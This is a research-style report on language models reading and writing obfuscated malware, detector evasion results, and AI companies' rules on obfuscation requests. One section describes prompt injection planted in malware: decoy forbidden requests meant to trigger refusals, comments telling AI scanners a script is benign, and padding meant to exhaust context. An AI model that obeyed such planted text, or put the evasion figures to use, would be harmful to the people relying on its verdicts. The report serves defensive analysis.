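A scanner can avoid judging obfuscated code if a tool first makes it readable again. Google's CASCADE does this for JavaScript. The language model Gemini finds the function that restores the hidden text, and conventional program analysis then puts the text back. *Poisoned Identifiers Survive LLM Deobfuscation* (Guzmán Lorenzo, 2026) cites a success rate of 98.93% on the standard output of one widely used obfuscator.

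Models working without such tools have generally done well on everything except encryption. Morales, Pastrana and Tapiador (2026), in *Benchmarking Large Language Models for IoC Recovery under Adversarial Code Obfuscation*, hid an IP address, the number that identifies a computer on a network, in 336 harmless JavaScript programs and made 12 disguised versions of each. Analysts search malware for these addresses because they can reveal the server it contacts. GPT-4 Turbo, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3 Sonnet and Grok-2 detected the address every time in programs disguised with Base64 encoding, renaming, dead code and flattening. A fifth model, Command-R7B, failed on the flattened programs. All five almost always failed when the address was encrypted, even with simple XOR and the key in the same file.

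The models sometimes invented an address instead. One of these, 192.168.17.101, appeared 206 times, nearly always in Gemini's answers. Addresses in that range are used only inside private networks, so an analyst who believed the answer might have searched their own network for an infected machine.

This test probably understates how well today's models can handle encryption. Most of the five models date from 2024, and they had to reply with only a short verdict and the address, which left no room to work through the decryption step by step. An agent that can run code could execute the program's own decryption routine.

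Compiled programs are harder, because compiling removes much of what makes code readable. *Can LLMs Deobfuscate Binary Code?* (2026) gave models the output of a decompiler, which translates machine instructions back into something like source code. The test programs had between one and six kinds of obfuscation. With all six, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 preserved 62.89% of the original meaning by the benchmark's measure, compared with 58.30% for a small model trained specifically to undo obfuscation and 54.62% for one trained on compiled code in general. On 500 functions from real malware, which the researchers had obfuscated themselves, reasoning models reduced code complexity by nearly 60%.

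Simplified code may not preserve the original's meaning, however. Decompiled code can't be run, so the benchmark estimates how well meaning is preserved by measuring similarity to the original, unobfuscated code. On programs with false branches, DeepSeek-R1 cut the estimated effort of reading the code by 63%, but similarity fell from 71.04% for the obfuscated version to 69.38% for the cleaned one. The model may have simplified the code partly by removing parts that mattered.

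Agents have improved quickly during 2026. In February, Grabowski, Strzaliński and colleagues (2026) published BinaryAudit, a set of tasks in which agents look for backdoors (hidden ways into a system) in compiled programs without the source code. The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, passed 49%. By October, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra solved 88.0% of the challenges in another benchmark, SRE-Bench, on the first attempt and 99.2% within four. Its earlier GPT-5.6 Sol solved 55.9% and 68.7%, according to *Frontier AI can now reverse-engineer software binaries* (Popular AI, 2026). SRE-Bench measures reverse engineering in general, so its scores aren't malware detection rates. *AI reverse engineering let researchers add a new feature to Slack* (Zorz, 2026) describes work that did include real malware. The security company Intezer used AI to rebuild source code for several compiled programs, including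 a backdoor belonging to the Russian espionage group Turla.

Opinions differ on how much protection obfuscation still offers against such agents. Early in 2026, a customer told the French security company Quarkslab that obfuscation was obsolete, and shared a walkthrough of a model recovering the hidden text from one of the customer's own protected libraries. Quarkslab called the claim "not right, but not entirely wrong either". Engineers at the software company Elastic, who worked with Claude Opus 4.6 in April, concluded that models can now break many kinds of obfuscation in a reasonable time, depending on the technique. They expect the makers of obfuscators to adapt, and they also studied how cheaply a model could write obfuscation aimed at other models.

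The ways agents fail suggest what that obfuscation might exploit. Nishizaka, Fujiwara and colleagues ran three agents on 24 reverse-engineering puzzles from security competitions and studied the logs of failed attempts. The agents failed in different ways depending on how the code was protected. They relied on patterns from their training, trusted what they observed too readily, ran out of room for long code, and kept following plans that had stopped working.

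Guzmán Lorenzo's experiments show that a language model can recover obfuscated code and still keep misleading names in it. The experiments used two harmless programs, one that arranges a network diagram and one that finds a route, whose variables were given misleading names before obfuscation. For instance, a force that pushes points apart was named "attraction". Claude Opus 4.6 recovered the code but kept wrong names in all 13 ordinary runs. Telling it to check the names against the mathematics made no difference in any of 12 runs, even though its comments often described the calculation correctly. Asking it to write a fresh version of the program removed most or all of the wrong names. The evidence covers only one model and two programs, but it gives analysts a reason to check what recovered code does before relying on its names.

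### Watching the program run

Run-time behaviour is harder to disguise, because every obfuscated copy of a piece of ransomware still has to overwrite the victim's documents. A rule that flags any program rewriting hundreds of documents within a minute can therefore catch copies that share no bytes. To avoid the rule, the malware's author has to change the attack, perhaps by overwriting files more slowly, which gives the victim more time to notice. The rule raises some false alarms, because backup and encryption software also handles many files at once.

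The main drawback of running files to analyse them is the machine time it takes. Running each of VirusTotal's roughly 680,000 new files a day for five minutes would keep about 2,400 virtual machines busy around the clock. Running each for forty minutes, the limit Mantovani and colleagues set in their study of packing, would require nearly 19,000 machines. Scanners therefore tend to run only the files that quicker checks have failed to classify.

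A test also shows only what the program did during that test. If the greeting function printed "hello" only on the first day of the month, a test on the second would record nothing. Malware can wait in the same way for a date, a command from its server or a particular kind of computer. Böke and Torka describe a technique called conditional code obfuscation, which ties malicious behaviour to the environment so that the program acts normally under observation. The security company ESET reports in *GuardBreaker* (September 2026) that the Russia-aligned group UAC-0099 has checked victims' machines for IDA, a program for reading machine code, and Wireshark, which records network traffic. Analysts can respond by changing the clock, running the program for longer or making the test machine look more like someone's office computer, all of which add to the work of testing.

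Böke and Torka left run-time evidence out of their study because they judged that general-purpose models could not yet read records of system calls and memory reliably. The separation between static and dynamic analysis is less important when agents do the work. Quarkslab now assumes an opponent that can compile, simulate and modify a program and then try again, using both kinds of analysis in one investigation.

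### Training detectors on rewritten variants

Another response is to train a detector on many versions of the same malware before attackers produce them. Tran, Dahle and colleagues (2026), in *Defending FCG-Based Malware Detectors Against Metamorphic Android Variants via LLM-Powered Code Refactoring*, tried this in November with detectors that represent an app as a function call graph, in which each point is a function and each arrow shows one function calling another. These detectors also receive numbers summarising each function's code, and rewriting a function can change those numbers even if the arrows stay the same.

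The detectors classified apps by malware family. Without extra training, they were right for 92% to 95% of ordinary test apps, but for only 55% to 59% of apps from a collection that differed from the training data. Tran and colleagues then had a small language model rewrite every function in 200 apps, half from the training set and half new to the detector. The accuracy of one type of detector fell to 48% on the rewritten training apps and 34% on the rewritten new ones.

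The researchers used a different model, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, to make variants for training the detectors. It either rewrote individual functions or reorganised groups of connected functions by splitting and merging them. The researchers concentrated on important parts of each app, and in some versions they used the detector itself to find the parts that most affected its answer. They also tried two methods that needed less computation: deleting functions at random, and adding random noise to the numerical summaries. The table gives accuracy for the same type of detector.

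| Extra training data | Differing collection | Rewritten training apps | Rewritten new apps |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.7% | 48% | 34% |
| Functions deleted at random | 58.5% | 63% | 39% |
| Individual functions rewritten | 62.0% | 67% | 43% |
| Noise added to all summaries | 61.9% | 72% | 43% |
| Groups reorganised, chosen with the detector's help | 64.4% | 70% | 44% |

The best method raised the detector's score by ten percentage points on rewritten apps it had not been trained on, but the detector still got more than half of them wrong. Random deletion, which needs no language model, produced half that gain. Each rewriting test used only 100 apps, so differences of a few points could be chance, although results on a different collection of apps also favour the language-model variants.

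It is hard to estimate from these figures how much malware would be missed, for two reasons. An app assigned to the wrong family has not necessarily been judged harmless, so an accuracy of 34% does not mean that 66% of the apps would get through. Also, the prompts asked for equivalent code, but nobody ran the rewritten apps to check that they still worked, so some of the variants that fooled the detector might have been useless to an attacker. Tran and colleagues expect larger models to produce better variants, but they used small open ones, partly because commercial models reject some of the prompts.

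### Text written for an AI analyst

Some malware authors now add text to their code to change the behaviour of any language model that reads it, which is a form of prompt injection. ESET named one example GuardBreaker, from an attack by UAC-0099 on a target in Ukraine. A comment in the script, which has no effect when the script runs, contains a decoy request for help building a nuclear weapon. The comment was apparently meant to make an AI scanner refuse the request and stop reading before it reached the lines that download the group's malware.

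ESET lists related tricks in malicious packages from public code libraries. Some packages contained fake instructions telling language models to report them as clean. Another repeated a short phrase tens of thousands of times to try to make the model hit its input limit before it reached the malicious script.

Fetterman counted 84 malware samples with text of this kind, from four families, collected between January 2025 and July 2026. The earliest, FRUITSHELL, gives an attacker remote control of a computer. It opens with a comment telling AI systems that the script only generates prime numbers, though the script contains no code to do so. Over the next 15 months, the same comment appeared word for word in nine unrelated scripts by at least four actors. This copying shows that the trick takes little effort, but not that it works. In tests at Talos, the best techniques influenced the outcome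 in the attacker's favour in about 35% of runs.

A 35% success rate matters if the model's verdict alone decides whether anyone examines a file, but it matters less if other checks follow. Results also depend on the model. Guzmán Lorenzo found that misleading comments, legal threats and similar inert text had no effect on Claude Opus 4.6 in any of seven tests. The model refused to help, however, when readable code contained functions that actually worked like malware. A refusal ends a person's request for help, but a scanner can use it as a reason to send the file for closer inspection.

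Text aimed at a model must be readable by that model, so, as Fetterman points out, it has to appear in plain language, where defenders can search for it. Ordinary obfuscation does not have this weakness. Cadieux (2026), in *Making sure the checks get printed*, a Talos newsletter, advises security teams to flag any commands inside a program that are addressed to analysis systems. A legitimate program has little reason to contain them. Such text can also accompany more serious threats. MANTLEMAZE, one of the four families, abuses flawed drivers to disable security software.

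Searching for commands will not catch every deception. Choi, Jung and colleagues (2026) found in *ALIBI* that direct instructions changed none of Gemini 2.5 Pro's 35 correct malware verdicts, whereas a plausible false account of the program changed 30. GPT-5.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 resisted better but often lowered their severity ratings or confidence. More broadly, Talos advises building analysis tools so that a model treats everything inside a sample as evidence and never as an instruction. ESET notes that today's models cannot dependably separate evidence from instructions, so the surrounding software has to limit the damage when a model gets it wrong.

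In *AI-Assisted Malware Analysis Tips*, Zeltser (2026) applies the same caution to agents, which can do more harm than a scanner if a sample takes control of them. He recommends running the agent in an isolated laboratory and allowing only the connections it needs, such as the one to the model provider. He also recommends hiding earlier reports on the sample from the agent, which may otherwise repeat their conclusions. The agent can plan the work and run the tools, but in his scheme a human analyst always verifies the findings and takes responsibility for the conclusion.

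## How well do language models obfuscate malicious code?

Language models can write obfuscated code as well as read it, and they go about it differently from conventional tools. A conventional obfuscator applies fixed rules. It might turn the delivery-charge function from the first section into this:

```python
def _0x3a1f(_0x9c2e):
    return _0x9c2e + 0x5
```

A language model can write a version that looks like a programmer's own work:

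```python
def total(price):
    delivery = 5
    amounts = [price, delivery]
    return sum(amounts)
```

Both return 25 when given 20. The first is obviously obfuscated, and the style of its names is a clue to the tool that made it. The second would not stand out in an ordinary program, and another request would probably produce something different.

The drawback is that a model predicts plausible code instead of applying a rule that somebody has checked. It might also return this:

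```python
def total(price):
    return round(price) + 5
```

This version gives 25 for a price of 20, but it also gives 25 for a price of 19.99, when the answer should be 24.99. Anyone who tested it only with whole numbers would miss the mistake.

Claims about how well models obfuscate code often conflate three measures: whether the rewritten code still works, how different it looks, and whether detectors miss it. A good score on one is weak evidence of a good score on the others. A rewrite with a rounding error looks different but is broken. Adding a blank line to a malicious script changes its hash and leaves it working, but most scanners would still recognise it.

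### Does the rewritten program still work?

The most direct comparison with a conventional tool used harmless code. In *On Obfuscating JavaScript Code Using Large Language Models*, Cîrstoiu and Heng (2025) had Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, repeatedly obfuscate 30 short JavaScript programs. Of its 500 rewrites, 364 (72.8%) passed all their tests, with success rates between 62% and 88% depending on the set-up. The output of JavaScript Obfuscator, a free tool, passed every test at all five settings. One of the model's mistakes was to declare a value constant and then try to change it. It did this in five of its ten attempts at one of the harder programs, and none of the ten worked.

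Errors matter more in longer programs. If a model rewrites each function correctly 72.8% of the time and its mistakes are independent, it would rewrite a whole 20-function program correctly in only 0.2% of attempts. At 99% per function, the figure would be 82%.

Conventional obfuscators also break programs. In *OBsmith*, Jiang, Zhu and Khurshid (2025) generated more than 3,000 JavaScript programs to test two popular obfuscators, including the one Cîrstoiu and Heng used. They found 11 previously unknown bugs that changed what a program did or stopped it from running. Developers can reproduce such a bug and fix it for all users, but a language model may make a mistake in one rewrite and not in the next.

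*Phantomware* (2026), a paper on training malware detectors, calls preserving functionality a key challenge for all methods that modify real malware. *LLMalMorph* (2025) is the largest test of this with a language model. It used Codestral, an open model with 22 billion parameters, to rewrite functions in the source code of ten Windows malware programs, including ransomware and password stealers, which produced 618 variants. One researcher spent 13.67 hours on repairs, or about 80 seconds per variant, mainly to get the code to compile. The researcher deliberately left the model's logic alone, even where it might be wrong.

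To check whether a variant still worked, the researchers recorded which Windows functions it called as it ran. They counted it as working if at least 96% of the original program's calls occurred in the original order. They report results only for variants that were flagged by fewer scanners than the original was. Among these, the share that still worked ranged from 19.6% for Conti to 85.7% for RedPetya, both ransomware. The simple average across the ten programs was about 52%.

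This test could wrongly pass a variant that makes the right calls with the wrong data. It could also wrongly fail some variants that do the same job, because the researchers asked for them to use different Windows functions.

Much stronger models were available by 2026. Hortea, Varlese and colleagues (2026), in *The Infinite Mutation Engine?*, used Claude Opus 4.6 to produce 200 versions of a Lua program that finds files, encrypts them and sends them to a server. They ran these only on decoy files, with a fake server on the same machine. The model wrote each version from a specification rather than by rewriting existing malware, so the results don't show how well it would preserve the behaviour of somebody else's program, since that behaviour may depend on details that no specification mentions.

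All 200 versions worked, but only because Hortea and colleagues had the model correct its code until it passed their tests, so the number that passed on the first attempt is more informative. When the researchers specified only what the program should do, 79 of 100 versions passed on the first attempt. When they also asked for each version to differ from earlier ones, 63 of 100 passed on the first attempt. The encryption code caused the most failures in both sets, partly because it has to be exactly reversible.

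Hortea and colleagues also tried seven very small open models, with 20 million to 1.5 billion parameters, on the file-finding part alone. The five smallest never succeeded. The largest produced working code in 126 of 2,480 attempts, or 5.1%. The researchers conclude that attackers still need a leading commercial model, but this evidence is too narrow to support that. Codestral has about 15 times as many parameters as the largest model they tried, and much larger open models are available to anyone who can run them.

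### How different do the versions look?

Mohseni and colleagues made an early attempt to measure this with MetamorphASM, a collection of 328,200 obfuscated code samples published with their study. The samples are in assembly language, a readable form of machine instructions. The researchers cut the code of ordinary Windows files into snippets of about 20 instructions and produced 109,400 samples with each of three techniques: inserting dead code, substituting registers and changing control flow. Scripts generated all the samples, so their number doesn't measure what language models can do.

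Mohseni and colleagues then asked the models of the time to make the same three kinds of change to snippets. They compared the results with the originals by entropy and textual similarity. Three malware analysts also ranked the output of eight models on 200 snippets, placing GPT-4o-mini first and DeepSeekCoder-v2 second overall.

The study treated a similarity score above 0.9 as a sign that a snippet still did the same thing. But changing "add 28" to "add 29" would barely affect the score and would still break the program. Copying the original scores even higher, and CodeT5, a small model the researchers had trained on their own samples, reached 0.99 on register substitution, often by returning the code unchanged. Mohseni and colleagues did not run the rewrites, which they considered impossible at this scale, or test them against detectors. Their results show that some models in 2024 could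 imitate simple obfuscation in short snippets, which falls far short of producing working malware.

Hortea and colleagues compared working programs and measured the difference in two ways. The first was tree edit distance, which compares the programs' structure. A program can be drawn as a tree, with each operation branching into the things it acts on. The tree for "price + 5" has a plus sign at the top and two branches, "price" and "5". The tree for "price − ~4" has a minus sign at the top, "price" on one branch, and a tilde on the other with "4" below it. Turning the first tree into the second takes three edits: replace the plus sign with a minus sign, replace the 5 with a 4, and insert the tilde. The distance is the number of edits divided by the number of points in the larger tree. The larger tree here has four points, so the distance is 3/4, or 0.75. Identical trees have a distance of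 0, and the maximum is 1.

The second measure was embedding distance, which is meant to reflect what code does more than how it is written. An embedding is a list of numbers that a language model produces to represent a piece of text or code. Code that the model treats as similar gets lists that point in similar directions. The lists (3, 4) and (6, 8) point in the same direction, so the distance between them is 0. The distance between (3, 4) and (4, 3) is 0.04. Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers, but the calculation is the same.

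The table gives the average distance between pairs of versions in each set of 100.

| Part of the program | Tree edit distance, variety not requested | Tree edit distance, variety requested | Embedding distance, variety not requested | Embedding distance, variety requested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding files | 0.35 | 0.38 | 0.07 | 0.08 |
| Encrypting them | 0.38 | 0.43 | 0.12 | 0.11 |
| Sending them | 0.24 | 0.26 | 0.17 | 0.10 |
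| Main script joining the parts | 0.09 | 0.38 | 0.03 | 0.14 |

Claude Opus 4.6 varied the structure of the first three parts considerably without being asked. For example, some versions of the file-finding code limited their search depth, which the specification did not call for. Requesting variety barely changed the average distances for these parts but more than quadrupled the average for the main script. It also removed near-duplicates. In the first set, 89 of the 100 encryption parts shared one basic design. In the second set, every design was different, and the two most similar versions had a tree edit distance of 0.26.

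Embedding distances were low throughout, as might be expected of programs that all do the same job. They fell for the encryption and sending parts when the researchers asked for variety. The distances for the sending part probably fell because most of the new versions encoded data and split it into pieces in the same way.

Larger distances don't always mean better obfuscation. The best of the very small models scored 0.45 for tree edit distance and 0.42 for embedding distance on the file-finding part, both higher than Claude Opus 4.6's scores. Hortea and colleagues attribute these high scores to poor code, which had stray sentences in the middle of files and called functions that don't exist.

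### Do detectors miss the result?

The most widely quoted success rate comes from *Now You See Me, Now You Don’t*, published in December 2024 by Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, which sells a detector for malicious JavaScript. Unit 42 had a language model rewrite a few hundred malicious scripts, and in 88% of cases the company's own classifier changed its label from malicious to benign. Unit 42 discarded any rewrite that behaved differently from the original according to its analysis tool, so the scripts counted probably still worked.

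But the 88% applies only to that one classifier. Unit 42 also used the classifier's own scores to choose among the rewrites, and an attacker who couldn't see those scores would probably succeed less often. The evidence about other products is thinner. Unit 42 reports significantly fewer detections on VirusTotal but gives figures for only one script, from a password-stealing page. Thirteen vendors flagged the original script, but none flagged the rewritten version, even four days later. Unit 42 then retrained its detector on rewritten scripts, much as Tran and colleagues later did for Android apps, and reports that it detected 10% more of the newer malicious scripts.

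*LLMalMorph* submitted all 618 of its variants to VirusTotal, and 449 (72.7%) had a lower detection rate (the share of scanners that flag a file) than the original programs. For five of the ten programs, every variant had a lower rate than the original, and the average drop per program ranged from 10 to 31 percentage points. The change was small for others, such as Conti, whose rate fell from 65.3% to an average of 63.7%.

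Fewer scanners detected these variants, but an average of 63% still flagged the rewritten versions of Fungus, a general-purpose criminal tool, compared with 74% for the original. If all antivirus products were equally common, a victim with one product would have roughly a one-in-ten chance that it would flag the original but miss the variant. The scanners on VirusTotal rely mainly on signatures and static analysis, so a product that watches programs as they run might still stop a variant that its VirusTotal version missed.

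If 72.7% of the variants had lower detection rates and about 52% of those still worked, then about 38% of all the variants had lower detection rates and still worked. This is a rough estimate because the ten programs contributed different numbers of variants.

*LLMalMorph* reports a success rate of up to 91% against a machine-learning detector. The 91% figure is for one kind of rewrite applied to one program. The researchers tried six kinds of rewrite on four programs, and in 15 of the 24 combinations no variant got past the detector. They couldn't measure evasion with two other detectors because those hadn't flagged any of the ten original programs.

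Asking a model to obfuscate malware could also make it easier to detect. In one test on a small virus, detection rose from 27% for the original to 41% for a variant the model had been told to obfuscate. The researchers suspect that the model added a well-known anti-analysis trick that scanners already look for. In Collberg and colleagues' terms, the change reduced the program's stealth.

### Do models make signatures obsolete?

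A model that can write every copy of a malicious program differently might leave no fixed pattern for a signature to match. Hortea and colleagues tested this with two kinds of static analysis, but not with antivirus products.

The first was clustering, which analysts use to sort new files into families. The study used DBSCAN, which forms a group wherever enough programs lie within a set distance of one another and labels the rest as noise. When the researchers requested variety and compared programs by structure, DBSCAN labelled 93% of the file-finding parts, 88% of the encryption parts and 90% of the main scripts as noise. An analyst relying on those results would not have seen that the programs belonged together.

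For the sending part, by contrast, noise fell from 81% to 2% when the researchers requested variety, because nearly all the versions fell into two groups that used different network protocols. The percentages also depend on the distance the method allows between neighbours. Hortea and colleagues set this separately for each comparison, between 0.05 and 0.35, choosing the value that separated groups most clearly. For the file-finding parts it was 0.125, although the average distance between two versions was 0.38. A looser setting would have correctly put more of them in one group, since they were all versions of the same program. The study included no unrelated programs, so it is unknown whether that setting would have grouped those with them too.

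Clustering by embeddings put all 100 versions into a single group for three of the four parts. Hortea and colleagues count this as a problem for defenders because the method could no longer tell the variants apart. But the similarity may help a defender who wants to recognise a family. It would be a problem only if harmless programs looked the same, and the study again included none.

In the second analysis, the researchers split the code into its smallest units, such as names and symbols, and looked for signatures, which are short runs of these units that many versions shared. They left out runs made up entirely of standard Lua vocabulary, which would also appear in harmless programs. One signature matched all 100 versions of the sending part, and one matched all 100 main scripts, whether or not the researchers had requested variety. The other parts needed two or three signatures at most.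 Since a complete program includes a main script, a single signature could catch every program in a set.

The reason is that the joints between the parts stayed the same. An obfuscated version of the delivery-charge function that keeps its original name shows how this works:

```python
def total(price):
    return price - ~4
```

The calculation has changed, but the rest of the program still calls a function named "total" and passes it a price, so a signature for the first line would also match the original. In the Lua programs, the main script likewise used fixed names to load the other files and call their functions.

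The study's specification fixed those names so that the researchers could test each part separately, which makes the perfect detection rate partly a result of the design. Hortea and colleagues expect that programs written as a single piece would lack these connection points and might be harder to catch. They also found the signatures by comparing all 100 versions. An analyst with only one sample would have to guess which lines would recur, though a few more samples would make that much easier. The researchers did not run the signatures on harmless Lua programs, so the false alarm rate is unknown.

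Evidence from malware in circulation is mixed. The security company Arctic Wolf collected 22,331 files with signs of AI involvement between February 2025 and February 2026. Signature-based antivirus products missed 39% of them at the time of collection, but Arctic Wolf gives no comparable figure for new malware written without AI, which signatures also tend to miss at first. Some of the files were too broken to run, and the collection was not limited to obfuscated malware.

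Arctic Wolf had found all these files with its own signatures, which matched traces such as tutorial-style comments, emoji and leftover citation markers from a chatbot's web search. When it ran some of the files in a laboratory, their behaviour was still detectable. Arctic Wolf has an interest in that conclusion because it sells products that detect behaviour, but it is plausible for the reasons given earlier.

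The claim that signatures are obsolete is therefore too strong. Models make file hashes useless against new variants, but so does any conventional tool that changes a single byte. Signatures based on shared code can still work when some code recurs from one version to the next. One study's specification guaranteed that recurrence, but it is not yet known how often it happens otherwise.

### Cost and comparison with conventional tools

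Each working program in the Hortea study cost $0.41 to generate, or $0.73 when the model was asked for variety. These prices include a discount that the provider gives when requests repeat the same text. Without it, they would be $0.44 and $1.16. The figures also appear to leave out the requests that tested the code, so the true cost was somewhat higher.

An attacker could afford a separate version for each of 1,000 victims, at $410 to $730 on the discounted figures. Conventional tools would cost even less, since JavaScript Obfuscator is free and a polymorphic engine costs almost nothing to run once written. A model mainly saves the attacker the work of writing the engine.

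*LLMalMorph* includes one of the few comparisons on real malware. The researchers ran four of their programs through Malguise, which modifies compiled files without a language model. The table shows the share of VirusTotal scanners that flagged each program, and the last column gives the proportion of the model's less-detected variants that still worked.

| Program | Original | Malguise | *LLMalMorph* average | Less-detected variants still working |
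|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fungus | 73.6% | 61.6% | 63.2% | 31% |
| Dexter | 83.0% | 78.2% | 72.2% | 67% |
| Conti | 65.3% | 66.7% | 63.7% | 20% |
| Babuk | 71.8% | 72.7% | 70.3% | 30% |

The language model did better than Malguise on three of the four programs, by 2 to 6 percentage points, which the researchers call a marginal improvement. The comparison is also uneven, because Malguise produced a single variant of each program and was designed to fool machine-learning classifiers, not the scanners on VirusTotal. The language model's averages include variants that no longer worked.

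On harmless JavaScript, the conventional tool JavaScript Obfuscator was more reliable than Llama 3.1 8B and changed the code more. Cîrstoiu and Heng scored each working rewrite for its similarity to the original, so a lower score means more change. Llama averaged between 0.30 and 0.48, depending on the set-up, compared with 0.18 to 0.25 for JavaScript Obfuscator's default setting. Llama also changed difficult programs less than easy ones. It is a small model from 2024, though, and the results for Claude Opus 4.6 suggest that a current model would make fewer mistakes.

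The main advantage of models may be that their output looks natural. Unit 42 applied similar techniques to the same scripts with a model and with Obfuscator.IO, the web version of JavaScript Obfuscator, and the entropy of the model's versions stayed much closer to that of the originals. Unit 42 argues that defenders can easily recognise the output of tools like Obfuscator.IO because these tools change code in predictable ways.

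However, code obfuscated with the tool is not necessarily malicious, because legitimate companies use it too. *CASCADE* reports that Obfuscator.IO is the JavaScript obfuscator malware authors use most, and that it significantly hinders Google's detection work. A malware author who wants to slow analysts down can therefore still get much of the benefit from a free tool, without the risk of a refusal.

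## Do AI companies' rules cover requests to obfuscate code?

Neither OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, nor Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, wants to help people write malware, but their published rules on obfuscation differ. OpenAI lets its models rework material that a user supplies and tells them to assume good intentions when a request is ambiguous. Anthropic listed obfuscation among the activities that it wanted its classifiers to block in Claude Fable 5, a model it released in 2026. Under these rules, a company that wants to disguise the code of its own app should get help from ChatGPT but might be blocked when using Claude. Researchers have tested whether the models behave as intended.

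### OpenAI's transformation exception

OpenAI's public Model Spec describes how the company wants its models to behave. The first version, *Model Spec* (2024), included an exception for what OpenAI called transformation tasks, such as translating, summarising or classifying a text. The assistant was to "never refuse the task of transforming or analyzing content" that the user had supplied. This took priority over the rules listed before it, including the one against facilitating illegal activity. The user had to supply the content itself, in a message or an uploaded file, rather than just a link or a title, and the assistant was not supposed to add significant new information.

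Taken literally, OpenAI's rule allowed anyone to paste in a malicious script and have its variables renamed, because the user supplied the script and meaningless names add no information. OpenAI was probably thinking of prose, since its two examples involved a translation about drugs and a document containing private details.

OpenAI has since narrowed the exception. In February 2025 it limited the exception to restricted content, excluding prohibited content, as thezvi explained in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*. In the October 2025 version of the Model Spec, OpenAI (2025) tells its models to comply only with "limited requests" of this kind. It also names more of the tasks covered, and two matter for code: formatting, which could include minification, and encoding, which would include Base64.

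The October 2025 version sets several limits:

- The assistant should output only material drawn from the user's input, and should not add disallowed content or refine dangerous details.
- It should not fill in missing parts of disallowed content or correct instructions meant for harmful activities.
- The exception lifts only the policies on restricted and sensitive content, which cover things like hazardous instructions, private data and gore. All other policies still apply.
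- It covers information and not actions, so an assistant may not do something forbidden on the grounds that it is only "translating" what the user wrote.

Claiming to do research does not widen the exception either, because OpenAI rules out adding new disallowed material even for research that seems legitimate.

OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list two later updates to the Model Spec, in December 2025 and August 2026. Both included minor edits that OpenAI did not itemise. OpenAI did not mention the transformation exception in either announcement, so the October 2025 rule is probably still in force in much the same form.

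### How the limits apply to code

The first limit appears to allow some obfuscation techniques and exclude others. If the user's input is the greeting function from the second section, renaming it only removes words, and encoding "hello" in Base64 only changes how the word is stored. The XOR version adds a key and a decoding step, dead code adds instructions, and a packer adds an unpacking program.

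But OpenAI's wording is ambiguous. It bars the assistant from adding disallowed content, but a decoding step is harmless by itself. It is also unclear whether making malware harder to detect counts as refining a dangerous detail. Obfuscation leaves the payload's behaviour unchanged, which suggests it doesn't, but the damage malware can do depends partly on how long it goes unnoticed. The two examples that accompany the October rule don't settle this. In one, the assistant translates a question about buying cannabis into German, and in the other it turns an alumni directory into a spreadsheet.

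A separate rule on illicit behaviour probably decides more cases. OpenAI tells the assistant to refuse when a user indicates an illicit purpose, even if it would give the same help in another context. For example, the assistant should answer a user who only asks for the volume of a spherical bomb with a radius of one metre, but refuse if the user wants to build the bomb and buy enough explosives to fill it.

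Under the rule, an assistant should refuse someone who asks for help hiding ransomware from antivirus software. If the same person pastes in part of the program and describes it as a licence check, their intent is unclear, so the assistant should assume the best and comply unless another rule forbids it. OpenAI does not allow the assistant to ask about the user's intent to decide whether to refuse.

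The rule doesn't require a model to believe every cover story. Code that plainly collects passwords and sends them to a stranger could indicate an illicit purpose whatever the user claims, and the rule also forbids improving a user's illicit plans. But a fragment that encrypts files or opens a network connection could belong to a backup program, so the decision depends more on the user's description as the fragment gets smaller.

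OpenAI accepted from the start that users could get answers by lying about their purpose. In OpenAI's *Introducing the Model Spec* (2024), the assistant refuses to give tips for getting away with shoplifting, but answers a user who claims to run a small shop and asks which methods to look out for. OpenAI acknowledged that a thief could ask the second question, and called this "an issue of human misuse rather than AI misbehavior". Its usage policies would apply, and it could take action against the account.

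The work is divided this way because an assistant, according to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), can rely only on what it sees in the current interaction and rarely knows the user's full situation or what will happen to its answer. The Model Spec does not cover monitoring and enforcement. OpenAI also describes it as a target, usually written up to three months ahead of how its models behave.

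### When the rewriting is the help

OpenAI justifies the transformation exception by saying that a user who already has some content can do little extra harm with a transformed copy, and that many other tools can encode, format or translate text without advanced AI. It adds that transformation has many legitimate uses, such as content moderation.

The first reason makes sense when a text is dangerous because of the facts it contains. Translating a bomb recipe into German, for example, tells the person who supplied it nothing new. The reason fails for obfuscated malware, because the attacker already has the harmful code and lacks only a version that scanners will miss. Whoever wrote the password-stealing script that Unit 42 tested would have gained a good deal from the rewrite, which no vendor on VirusTotal flagged.

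The second reason is stronger. If an assistant refuses to rename variables or encode text in Base64, the user can get the same result from a free tool within minutes. Refusing would do little to protect victims, and it would inconvenience the many developers who obfuscate their own products.

But the second reason holds only if the model does roughly what the other tools do, and a model's rewrites can look more natural and vary more from one copy to the next. An assistant can also repair a version that no longer runs, which helps an attacker who couldn't fix it alone. The availability of free tools is a good argument for allowing basic renaming and encoding, but a weaker one for allowing natural-looking rewrites of a program that steals passwords.

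A rule based on this second reason would depend on what the model adds beyond existing tools. The October 2025 rule depends instead on whether the material came from the user, which is easier to judge but matters less for obfuscation. Almost every obfuscation request starts with the user's own material, so this test does little to separate a casino-game developer from a thief.

### Anthropic's policy and classifiers

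Anthropic's *Usage Policy* forbids users to create or distribute malware, or to bypass endpoint protection (the security software on individual computers) without authorisation. It allows legal security research on systems that the user owns or has permission to test. These rules do not prevent a company from obfuscating its own product.

Anthropic enforces the policy partly through classifiers, which can be stricter than the policy. After returning Claude Fable 5 to service in 2026, Anthropic published what the model's cybersecurity classifiers should and should not block, sorting requests into four categories. In the table, penetration testing means attacking a system with the owner's permission to find its weaknesses, and an exploit is code that takes advantage of a vulnerability.

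| Category | Anthropic's reasoning | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Helps attackers far more than defenders, is overtly criminal or could do very serious harm | Ransomware, malware debugging, obfuscation, packing | Block all |
| High-risk dual use | Routine for security professionals, but harmful without authorisation | Penetration testing, writing exploits | Block until Anthropic can better limit access to trusted users |
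| Low-risk dual use | Tends to help defence more than attack | Scanning public systems, finding vulnerabilities that other models can find | Allow many, but block a large fraction |
| Benign use | Little or no chance of abuse | Debugging, malware reverse engineering, studying logs | Allow, apart from false alarms |

Anthropic lists obfuscation and packing under "defense evasion", alongside bypassing antivirus software and tampering with logs. It acknowledges that defenders regularly use some of these methods, but prohibits them because they could do a lot of harm and often occur in real attacks.

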